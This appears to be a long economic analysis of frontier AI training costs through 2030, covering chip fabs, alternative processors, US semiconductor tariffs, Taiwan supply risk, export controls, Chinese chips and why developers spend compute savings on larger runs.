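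A small Terafab is more believable. Tesla plans to spend about $3 billion on a research factory in Texas that could make a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). SpaceX would run the high-volume factory. Musk plans to use Intel's 14A process, which he called "not yet totally complete" (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Terafab will use Intel's 14A process technology*). Using Intel's process would avoid years of research. But Musk has no background in chipmaking and often misses his own deadlines, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026), and he put "big error bars" on the 2028 target for volume production (Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026)). If Terafab reached 30,000 wafers a month,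 it would supply about 6.5 gigawatts of chips a year, less than 1% of its goal but enough for several very large data centers.

Nvidia or Google couldn't quickly move an existing chip to any of these factories, because designers lay out a chip for one manufacturer's process, using that manufacturer's design rules. Grunewald and Phenicie say designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer. Designers have to be working on a chip by about now for it to come out of an Intel 14A factory in 2028.

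### What a faster processor leaves unchanged

More radical proposals replace the digital processor itself. How much they could help depends on how much of a training run is arithmetic. If arithmetic takes a fraction f of the time and a new processor does it s times as fast, then:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

At 35% utilization, a chip does the equivalent of full-speed arithmetic 35% of the time. Doubling its peak speed would shorten a training run by 17.5%, and even an infinitely fast processor would shorten it by only 35%, because delays from memory, communication between chips and software would remain. This calculation is simplified, since some of the arithmetic happens during those delays, but it explains why Nvidia speeds up memory and networking as well as the processor in every generation.

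Hardware failures also take up time. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* (2024) estimates that developers could halve the cost of a run on 50,000 GPUs by saving progress faster and using software that keeps running when a group of chips drops out. It assumes that a GPU fails once every 950,000 hours, a figure from a data sheet. In Meta's Llama 3 run, GPUs and their memory failed about ten times as often. Meta still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time, so the best developers had probably already made most of this saving by 2024.

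### Light, analog circuits and superconductors

Frontier training already uses optical links, which carry data between chips as light while ordinary processors do the computing. Google's TPU clusters use tiny mirrors to redirect the beams and rewire the network within moments. The next step is to build the optical parts into the network switch instead of using separate plug-in modules. Nvidia says this cuts the power for each connection from 30 watts to 9. By its estimate, a very large cluster needs six such connections per GPU, so the change saves 126 watts per GPU out of about 1.8 kilowatts. A data center could then run about 7% more chips on the same power supply and cut its yearly cost per chip by almost 3%. The first of these switches reached customers in 2026, so the saving can arrive before 2030.

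Optical processors multiply numbers using light. One number sets the brightness of a beam, another sets how much of the beam a component lets through, and the light that comes out represents the product. The multiplication takes hardly any energy, but the chip must convert every number from digital form into light and back. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published results in *Nature* for an optical processor that ran several existing AI models accurately. It did 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion per watt at similar precision. Lightmatter now concentrates on selling optical links.

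Analog in-memory chips avoid moving data by computing inside the memory. Each cell in a grid stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, the current through each cell is voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column, so the grid multiplies the voltages by a whole matrix of parameters in one step. In 2023, IBM demonstrated a chip with 35 million cells and used it for speech recognition. A model with a trillion parameters would need nearly 30,000 of those chips even at one cell per parameter. Training is harder still because it must adjust every parameter thousands of times by tiny, exact amounts, and the cells respond unevenly and wear out.

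Superconducting logic runs at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where some metals lose all electrical resistance. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University built a simple superconducting processor and estimated that it was about 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary chips, even including the power for cooling. It worked on 4-bit numbers and had about 20,000 switching elements, while an H100 has four million times as many transistors. Nobody has made superconducting memory dense enough for a large model, so the parameters would have to stay in ordinary DRAM outside the refrigerator, and moving them would take most of the running time.

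None of the last three can train a large model today. The main argument for them is that they would use less energy, but electricity is only 7% of a data center's cost. A processor that drew very little power would also need a smaller building and less cooling, but everything apart from the servers makes up only 40% of the cost, and the memory and network would still need power. An analog or superconducting server that cost twice as much per FLOP as Nvidia's would therefore raise the cost of training even if it used no electricity.

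Of the unusual chip designs, the closest to practical use is from the American company Cerebras, which makes a conventional digital processor out of a whole silicon wafer. The processor has 44 gigabytes of fast memory on the wafer itself and uses no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Customers have trained models with tens of billions of parameters on it. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity, but to answer users' requests rather than to train models.

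### From the first experiment to volume production

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows how long a new manufacturing method can take to reach production. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986. ASML delivered its first prototype machines to research centers in 2006. Volume production began around 2019, about 33 years after the first images and 13 years after the prototypes. Much of the delay came from light sources that were too weak for production.

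High-NA is going faster because it builds on machines that already work, but TSMC won't use it in volume until 2030, six years after Intel installed the first commercial system. Even a larger mask will take ASML and its partners seven years. If xLight went from its 2028 prototype to volume production three times as fast as EUV did, it would get there in about 2032. Changes that fit existing factories arrive much sooner. Nvidia began selling the H100, which supports 8-bit arithmetic, in 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used 8-bit arithmetic to train a leading model by the end of 2024.

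AI could shorten some of these delays. Google reported in 2021 that an AI program could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers weeks or months. It has used the program for several generations of TPUs, though some outside researchers disputed how much better it was than existing software. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

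A shorter design cycle would help more. TPU generations have come 15 to 27 months apart, and Nvidia's last two came about 24 months apart. If AI cut the interval from 24 months to 15 and each generation improved as much as before, price-performance would grow 56% a year instead of 32%. That is optimistic, because some of each generation's gain comes from new manufacturing processes, which AI can't speed up as easily. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so engineers wait that long to see the full result of a change, and a new factory takes years to build.

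A chip that designers start today will reach data centers in about 2028, so the faster pace could affect only the last two years of the decade. At the end of 2030, a training run of fixed size would cost about a quarter of today's price, instead of a third without the faster pace.

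## Tariffs, export controls and dependence on Taiwan

An AI chip usually crosses several borders before it reaches an American data center. SK Hynix ships memory from South Korea to Taiwan, TSMC packages it there with the processor, and other companies build the finished chip into a server, often in Taiwan or Mexico. Governments can tax or block the product at each border. They can also lower its cost, for instance with a subsidy, but many policies only move the cost to another company or country.

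### American tariffs in December 2026

The American government taxes these imports mainly under two laws. Section 232 of a 1962 law covers imports that threaten national security, and Section 301 of a 1974 law covers foreign trade practices that the government considers unfair.

Since January 15, 2026, a Section 232 tariff of 25% has applied to a few advanced chips. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), scores each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The tariff covers chips that score 14,000 to 17,500 or 20,800 to 21,100, if their memory speed is also within set limits. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). A White House fact sheet lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X among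 the chips covered, according to Supply Chain Dive. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, too high for the tariff to apply.

The tariff's narrow range makes sense if it is meant as a charge on sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s there in return for 25% of the revenue. The chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan, and customs officials collect the money then. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but not under this proclamation.

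The tariff also exempts chips for American data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, as any frontier training site would. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) credits this exemption with letting $143.2 billion of processing units into the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The tariff would not have applied to the newest chips even without the exemption.

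The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the market for data center chips by July 1, but it still hadn't published one in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The proclamation outlines a second phase with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the government wants a broad chip tariff of this kind, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

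Section 301 is the other source of uncertainty. On November 25 the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) proposed tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of building too much manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists maximum rates of 15% for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, 18% for Malaysia and Thailand, and 20% for China. None of these tariffs is in effect, and hearings start in late January. USTR hasn't yet made a finding on Mexico.

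The draft tariffs on Taiwan exempt servers, processors, memory and network switches, according to 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, a Taiwanese news report. The draft tariffs on South Korea also exempt semiconductors and computer equipment, according to 안 (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. But Taiwanese power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers imported separately are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A company that imported these parts to assemble a server rack in Texas would therefore pay tariffs that it would avoid by importing the complete rack. This would discourage American manufacturing, which the tariffs are supposed to encourage.

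### What a tariff adds to the price of a server

A tariff applies to the import price, which normally includes the chip designer's profit. On a $35,000 B200, a 25% tariff would be $8,750, more than the $6,400 it costs to make the chip. At the $39,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's data center model, the tariff on a 72-chip rack would be about $700,000.

| Tariff | Price of a server | Yearly data center bill |
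|---|---|---|
| Current 25% chip tariff, with its exemptions | no change | no change |
| 15% on power and cooling parts shipped separately | +0.75% | +0.45% |
| 25% on the same parts | +1.25% | +0.75% |
| 25% on whole servers | +25% | +15% |

The two middle rows are based on such parts making up 5% of a server's price. The case in the last row would add about $1.3 billion to the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data center, or $74 million to a training run that cost as much as Grok 4, which is twice what free electricity would save.

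CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) reaches almost the same result, a 15.6% tax on data center construction. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, wants the exemption extended. Its estimate assumes that buyers would pay nearly all of the tariff, because CCIA sees no American alternative to the imported chips. In a shortage, though, Nvidia already charges about as much as buyers will pay, so part of a tariff might come out of its margin. If half did, the yearly bill would rise by 7.5%. But Nvidia could instead sell the chips in countries without the tariff, so American buyers would probably pay more than half.

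The tariff applies only to chips that enter the United States, so developers could respond by building elsewhere. In November the American government agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A tariff on servers would make places like Qatar more attractive for training.

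Tariffs already in force on other goods add at most a few percent to the yearly bill. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* describes 50% duties on steel, aluminum and copper products, which go into buildings, racks, cooling equipment and cables. Everything in a one-gigawatt data center except the computing hardware costs about $14 billion. If these metals made up a tenth of that and cost the full 50% more, the yearly bill would rise by about 1%.

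*AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025*, by Instrumental, a company that sells software to electronics manufacturers, estimates that tariffs came to $120,000 per AI rack that year. That is about 4% of the price of a rack and 2.6% of the yearly bill. The Supreme Court struck down the broadest of the 2025 tariffs in February 2026, so the current figure is probably lower. Even removing every tariff would therefore save a developer perhaps 2 or 3%.

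### Making chips in Arizona

The government also pays chipmakers to build in the United States. It awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona, and a tax credit covers 35% of the cost of a chip factory and its machines if construction starts by the end of 2026. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. The research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. American construction and labor are much more expensive, but machines make up most of a wafer's cost, and ASML charges about the same for its machines everywhere.

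This premium has little effect on the cost of training, because processor wafers make up only about 2% of a data center's cost. If all of them came from Arizona at a 20% premium, the data center would cost 0.4% more, or 1.7% more if Nvidia kept its margin at 75% of the price. The subsidies offset part of the premium, but they won't make Arizona chips cheaper than Taiwanese ones.

Tariff relief may matter more to TSMC than the grants. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on a deal that, according to the National Law Review, includes at least $250 billion in Taiwanese credit guarantees and better tariff treatment for companies that expand in the United States. While a company builds an American factory, it can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned output without paying Section 232 tariffs. A company building a factory for 30,000 wafers a month could therefore import 75,000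 wafers a month tariff-free. It isn't clear how this allowance would apply to chips imported inside servers from Mexico.

### If production in Taiwan stopped

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could stop production. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, a tenth of its yearly output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated that a year without Taiwan's processors would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue.

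Staff of the U.S. International Trade Commission calculated in 2023 that a large disruption in Taiwan could raise the prices American manufacturers pay for processors and similar chips by up to 59%. That average includes many simple chips that other countries also make. The increase would be much larger for AI chips, which have hardly any other source.

Existing data centers would keep running, so training wouldn't stop. But computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, and losing a year of that progress would make a later run about a third more expensive than it would otherwise have been. Scarcity would raise the cost further. The rent for a B200 rose by 80% between April and December 2026 even though the supply of chips was growing.

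The risk of an interruption to Taiwan's chip supply raises the expected cost of training even if no interruption occurs. Suppose the chance of an interruption is 2% a year, and it would double the cost of computing for two years. The expected loss each year is then 4% of the annual computing bill. On those assumptions, paying up to 1.7% more for Arizona chips would be reasonable insurance, but they wouldn't protect buyers yet, because TSMC has had to send AI wafers from Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging. The packaging company Amkor doesn't plan to start production in Arizona until 2028.

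A shortage of raw materials could also interrupt production. China announced export restrictions on critical minerals in October 2025 and later suspended them until November 2026. The episode made prices volatile, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Chip factories use so little of most such materials that higher prices hardly affect the cost of a wafer. The same is true of helium, which comes largely from the United States and Qatar and is used to cool wafers. But if a factory ran out of a cheap material, it could have to leave expensive machines idle.

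### Export controls and who gets the chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and blocked sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 in April 2025, but later loosened the restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

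Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, sellers now need a license for advanced chips that will go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule covers outside data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and in five other countries.

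Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centers. Computing prices would not reflect this delay, because Moonshot would be unable to rent enough chips at any price.

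The rule slightly lowers costs for American developers because chips that Chinese companies had rented return to the market, though too few to end the shortage. The deal with Qatar raises their costs by letting another large buyer compete for the same chips. As long as TSMC and the memory makers sell everything they can produce, export rules mainly determine who gets it.

### China's own chips, memory and lithography machines

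The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). China is therefore the only large test of whether a separate supply chain could make computing cheaper. Ascend chips from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, made up about 6% of AI chips sold worldwide in 2025.

Huawei can't use TSMC, so it relies mostly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers with older machines that use a longer wavelength and has to expose each of those layers several times. The extra steps take time and cause more defects, which leaves fewer good chips per wafer. Huawei rates its Ascend 950, announced for 2026, at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's B200 from 2024.

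Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips and has nearly twice the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, but it costs three times as much and draws four times the power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*

High-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit. ChinaTalk reported that Huawei depended on a shrinking stock of foreign memory and had not yet built a CloudMatrix entirely from Chinese parts. In September 2025 Huawei announced memory of its own design for the newer Ascend 950. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, planned to start making HBM3 in 2026, two generations behind the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin chips.

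China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype that produces EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 13 years to get from prototypes to volume production. A team that can copy a known design should be faster, but it probably won't reach volume production before the early 2030s.

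### What a dollar of computing buys in China and the United States

ChinaTalk compares the cost of building a 400-megawatt data center and running it for three years. The comparison uses industrial electricity prices of 6 cents per kWh in China and 9 cents in the United States. The speeds are estimates for training, in quadrillions of FLOP per second, and allow for the time chips spend waiting for memory.

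| | US, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei | China, Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity, three years | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Staff, three years | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
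| Speed | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Speed per $1 million | 24 | 18 | 14 |

A dollar therefore buys about a quarter less computing in China on Huawei's chips than it does in the United States. Even free electricity in China wouldn't close the gap, because it would raise the Huawei figure only from 18 to 19. China saves $1.6 billion from cheaper construction, compared with $0.19 billion from cheaper electricity. Huawei would have to cut the price of a CloudMatrix from $8 million to about $4.9 million to match the American site.

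ChinaTalk concludes that H200s would give China about as much computing per dollar as an American site gets, but its totals don't support that. It assumes a high price, $450,000 for an eight-chip server. At $322,500, the bottom of its price range, the H200 figure for computing per dollar would rise to about 18, the same as Huawei's. H200s would still help Chinese developers, because Huawei can't make enough chips to fill many sites of this size.

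The comparison leaves out most of the network and the ordinary servers. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the American site would cost $24 billion before electricity and staff, well below the $38 billion in Epoch AI's model. Including the missing items would probably increase the American advantage per dollar, since they would cost roughly the same at both sites while the Huawei site does half the work. The result also depends on how often chips wait for memory. If both systems ran at their peak 16-bit speeds, the American advantage would grow from 1.3-fold to about 1.7-fold.

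Cheap and plentiful electricity does help China use Huawei's chips, which do less work per watt. A country that can connect large data centers to the grid quickly can supply the extra power these chips need. This gives China more computing, but at a higher cost per FLOP.

### The best case for savings

The largest savings would come from installing Nvidia's best chips in places where construction is cheap. By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese data center with GB200s bought at the American price would cost about $8.4 billion, 19% less than an American one with the same computing power. If the items ChinaTalk leaves out were included, the saving would be closer to 12%.

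Chinese developers would get this saving only if the American government allowed sales of the most advanced American chips to China, and it has just tightened its controls. The sales would also have to wait until the chip shortage ends, because otherwise Chinese buyers would bid for chips that American developers want and make training in the United States more expensive. The new memory factories should ease the shortage noticeably in 2028, so looser controls before then would mostly move chips from one country to another. Selling EUV machines to China wouldn't help before 2030, because ASML already sells all it can make.

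Chinese chips sold worldwide could eventually put pressure on Nvidia's prices. Huawei would first have to cut its price per unit of computing by more than a third and make far more chips than it does now. Even then, a draft ban on Chinese equipment in American data centers, which Stan mentions, might prevent American developers from buying the chips. A Chinese offer could help developers in other countries negotiate with Nvidia, whose margin is large enough to allow a substantial discount.

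Chinese memory could have an effect sooner because it doesn't have to go into an AI chip. If CXMT sold more ordinary DRAM to makers of phones and PCs, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could use more of their own wafers for AI. Moving 100,000 wafers a month to AI would supply memory for about 7 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year. If that helped halve memory prices from their predicted 2027 level, the yearly bill would fall by about 9%, mostly reversing the recent increase.

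Phone and PC makers would have to accept CXMT's chips on a large scale, and some may hesitate, because from December 2027 American law bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain them. CXMT also needs new factories, which take two to three years to build, so it would have to start construction by the end of 2027 to affect prices in 2030. The other memory makers plan to open several large factories in 2027 and 2028, and may have lowered prices by 2030 without additional supply from China.

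## Why cheaper computing has led to larger training runs

When computing gets cheaper, the leading developers usually spend the saving on larger training runs, so their bills don't fall. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about $200,000 of computing to train its translation system GNMT in 2016. Training Grok 4 nine years later cost $490 million, an average increase of about 2.4-fold a year, even though computing became much cheaper over that period.

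### The cost of a fixed level of ability

Training a model to a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, is getting cheaper, even as training whichever model leads at the time is getting more expensive. People who disagree about whether training costs are falling are sometimes talking about these two different costs.

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability can fall quickly. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 of Google's TPUs for a week, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat, a small training program written by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, produced a slightly better model in three hours on eight H100s for about $73, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

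Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall in training costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests splitting a 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better training data. The split is a rough guess, but the hardware factor matches the long-run trend in chip prices.

Researchers usually measure software progress separately, as the yearly reduction in the computing needed for a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold reduction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 50. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025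 and includes post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing for a fixed ability |
|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms only | 1.3-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers often draw a trend line through a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that this method has sometimes given absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

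Even with a gain of only threefold a year, combined with 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, the cost of a given ability falls 4.2-fold a year. A model as good as Grok 4 would cost $117 million after one year and $6.6 million after three. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would cost $180,000 after three years, which is hard to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski are more cautious, writing that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be replicated for single-digit millions in 2026. Their own figures imply a faster fall. If the computing needed halves every eight months, as they say, and hardware also improves, the $40 million cost of GPT-4 would have fallen to less than $1 million by 2026.

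Part of this saving depends on someone else having already paid to train a larger model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT language model and took 3% as much computing to train. A developer can't distill a model that nobody has trained yet, so the method makes it cheaper to catch up with a leading model than to develop one first.

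Some of the efficiency gains also appear only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper estimates that two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run could account for most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023. If so, a developer that had kept its runs small would have missed much of the improvement. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times as large.

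### Wider access and better performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the cost of a fixed ability can fall while the leading developers keep spending more. They describe a model's performance p with two functions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training computation, f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects: an "access effect", which lets a developer reach the same performance for less money, and a "performance effect", which lets it reach higher performance for the same money.

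Suppose a large company, a medium-sized company and a single researcher each have a constant budget. As computing gets cheaper, the large company is the first to train a model that can do some new task. The medium-sized company can do the same a few years later, and eventually so can the researcher. By then, the large company has used the same improvements to train a better model. A developer can therefore keep the whole saving if it only wants to match last year's models, but one that wants to lead spends it on better performance.

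The large company would stop doing this if better performance were no longer worth anything. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so cheaper computing has simply made digit readers cheaper. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. General-purpose models don't seem to be near a ceiling, since customers keep paying more for better models.

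Assuming constant budgets is a simplification. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else, which widens their lead. Large developers have also become more secretive about their algorithms, so smaller developers don't get every improvement.

### How much of the growth comes from higher spending

The growth in the cost of the leading run follows from two other rates:

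yearly growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in computation per dollar

According to Epoch AI, training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and its cost 3.5-fold a year. These rates fit the chip data reasonably well. If chips had improved at their long-run rate of 32% a year, cost would have grown 3.8-fold a year, and at the 49% measured since 2023 it would have grown 3.4-fold. Cottier and colleagues measured slower cost growth, 2.4-fold a year, partly because their data start in 2016 and end in 2023.

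At these rates, the leading run uses 125 times as much computation after three years. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 2.9, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of 43. Epoch AI similarly concludes that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending.

Hardware breakthroughs would have to raise computation per dollar fivefold every year to keep the cost of the leading training run constant, because the computation used in that run grows fivefold a year. If computation per dollar doubled every year, which is much faster than either measured trend, the cost would still grow 2.5-fold a year. The estimate of fivefold growth in training computation is less certain for recent models, because developers of closed models have released little information since early 2025.

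### Savings measured in months of growth

A one-time saving lowers the cost of the leading run until growth brings it back to where it was. The time this takes is:

months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − saving)) ÷ ln(yearly growth in cost)

Suppose the price of all computing halves in January, so a training run that would have cost a developer $1 billion costs $500 million. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the developer's newest run will cost $1 billion again by mid-October.

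| Change | Saving | Months offset at 2.4-fold growth | Months offset at 3.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free electricity | 7% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Memory at half its predicted 2027 price | 9% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia's gross profit per chip halved | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia's whole operating profit removed | 40% | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| All computing at half price | 50% | 9.5 | 6.6 |

None of these changes offsets even a year of growth in training costs. Growth would exceed added costs just as quickly. A 25% tariff on whole servers would raise a data center's yearly bill by 15%, adding as much to the cost of training as about two months of growth at the slower rate.

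The table assumes that developers keep to the same schedule of larger runs after the price of computing falls. If they instead spend the savings on more computing right away, their training bill doesn't fall even for a few months. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months at the current rate, so halving the price would let developers do their next, larger run about five months earlier.

### Why developers spend the savings

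A developer's computing budget depends on how much money it can raise and how much it expects to earn, and cheaper chips reduce neither. If investors agreed to finance a $140 billion training system in 2030 and chips then cost half as much as planned, the developer would be far more likely to build a larger system than to build the planned one and return much of the money, because the investors were paying for as large a system as their money could buy. Google already gets its chips for less than most of its rivals do, and it uses them to train larger models rather than to reduce its spending.

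Competition strengthens this incentive. If two developers have equally good models and only one spends its savings on a larger run, the other may lose customers. In some markets even a small lead is worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, and lawsuits, where only one side can win. Both developers might be better off if neither enlarged its runs, but neither can count on the other to hold back.

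OpenAI has used better chips to get more computing rather than to slow its expansion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Their power capacity roughly tripled each year and their computing power grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI has committed $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

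Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, at fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It has also agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much the companies spend on training. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a better idea of what the capacity makes possible. In late 2025 the largest data center could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Developers could train another GPT-4 for a small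 fraction of the original cost, but they use the capacity for larger runs and more experiments instead.

Customers provide much of the money for larger training runs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It describes a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing needed to make still better models. The total would be somewhat lower under OpenAI's accounting, because OpenAI counts only its share of sales through cloud companies, while Anthropic counts the full price.

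Higher revenue and the hope of much more explain the growth in spending better than cheaper computing does, and they would probably have pushed spending up even if chips had never become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the growth a "classic Jevons Paradox", after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. The comparison is only partly right. Jevons thought that efficiency itself caused the extra use, but the price of AI computing hasn't fallen nearly fast enough to explain a 3.5-fold yearly rise in spending. In 2026 chip rents even rose, and developers still spent far more than the year before.

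### Limits on finance and supply

If the leading run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027, growth of 2.4-fold a year would raise the cost to $33 billion by the end of 2030, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would raise it to $150 billion. The higher figure is very unlikely, because if final runs still account for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending, the developer of a $150 billion run would have to spend more than $600 billion on R&D compute. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers will total about $1 trillion in 2026.

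Money doesn't seem to be limiting training runs yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue jumped. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centers. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on the TPU loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028.

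Lenders charge more when they take the risk themselves. The largest group of loans with Broadcom's support carries 5.75% interest, while the loans without it carry 8.5%. Over five years, the higher rate would raise the yearly cost of servers by nearly 8% and a data center's total bill by almost 5%. The increase in the total bill is about two thirds of what free electricity would save. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of the difference in rates, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

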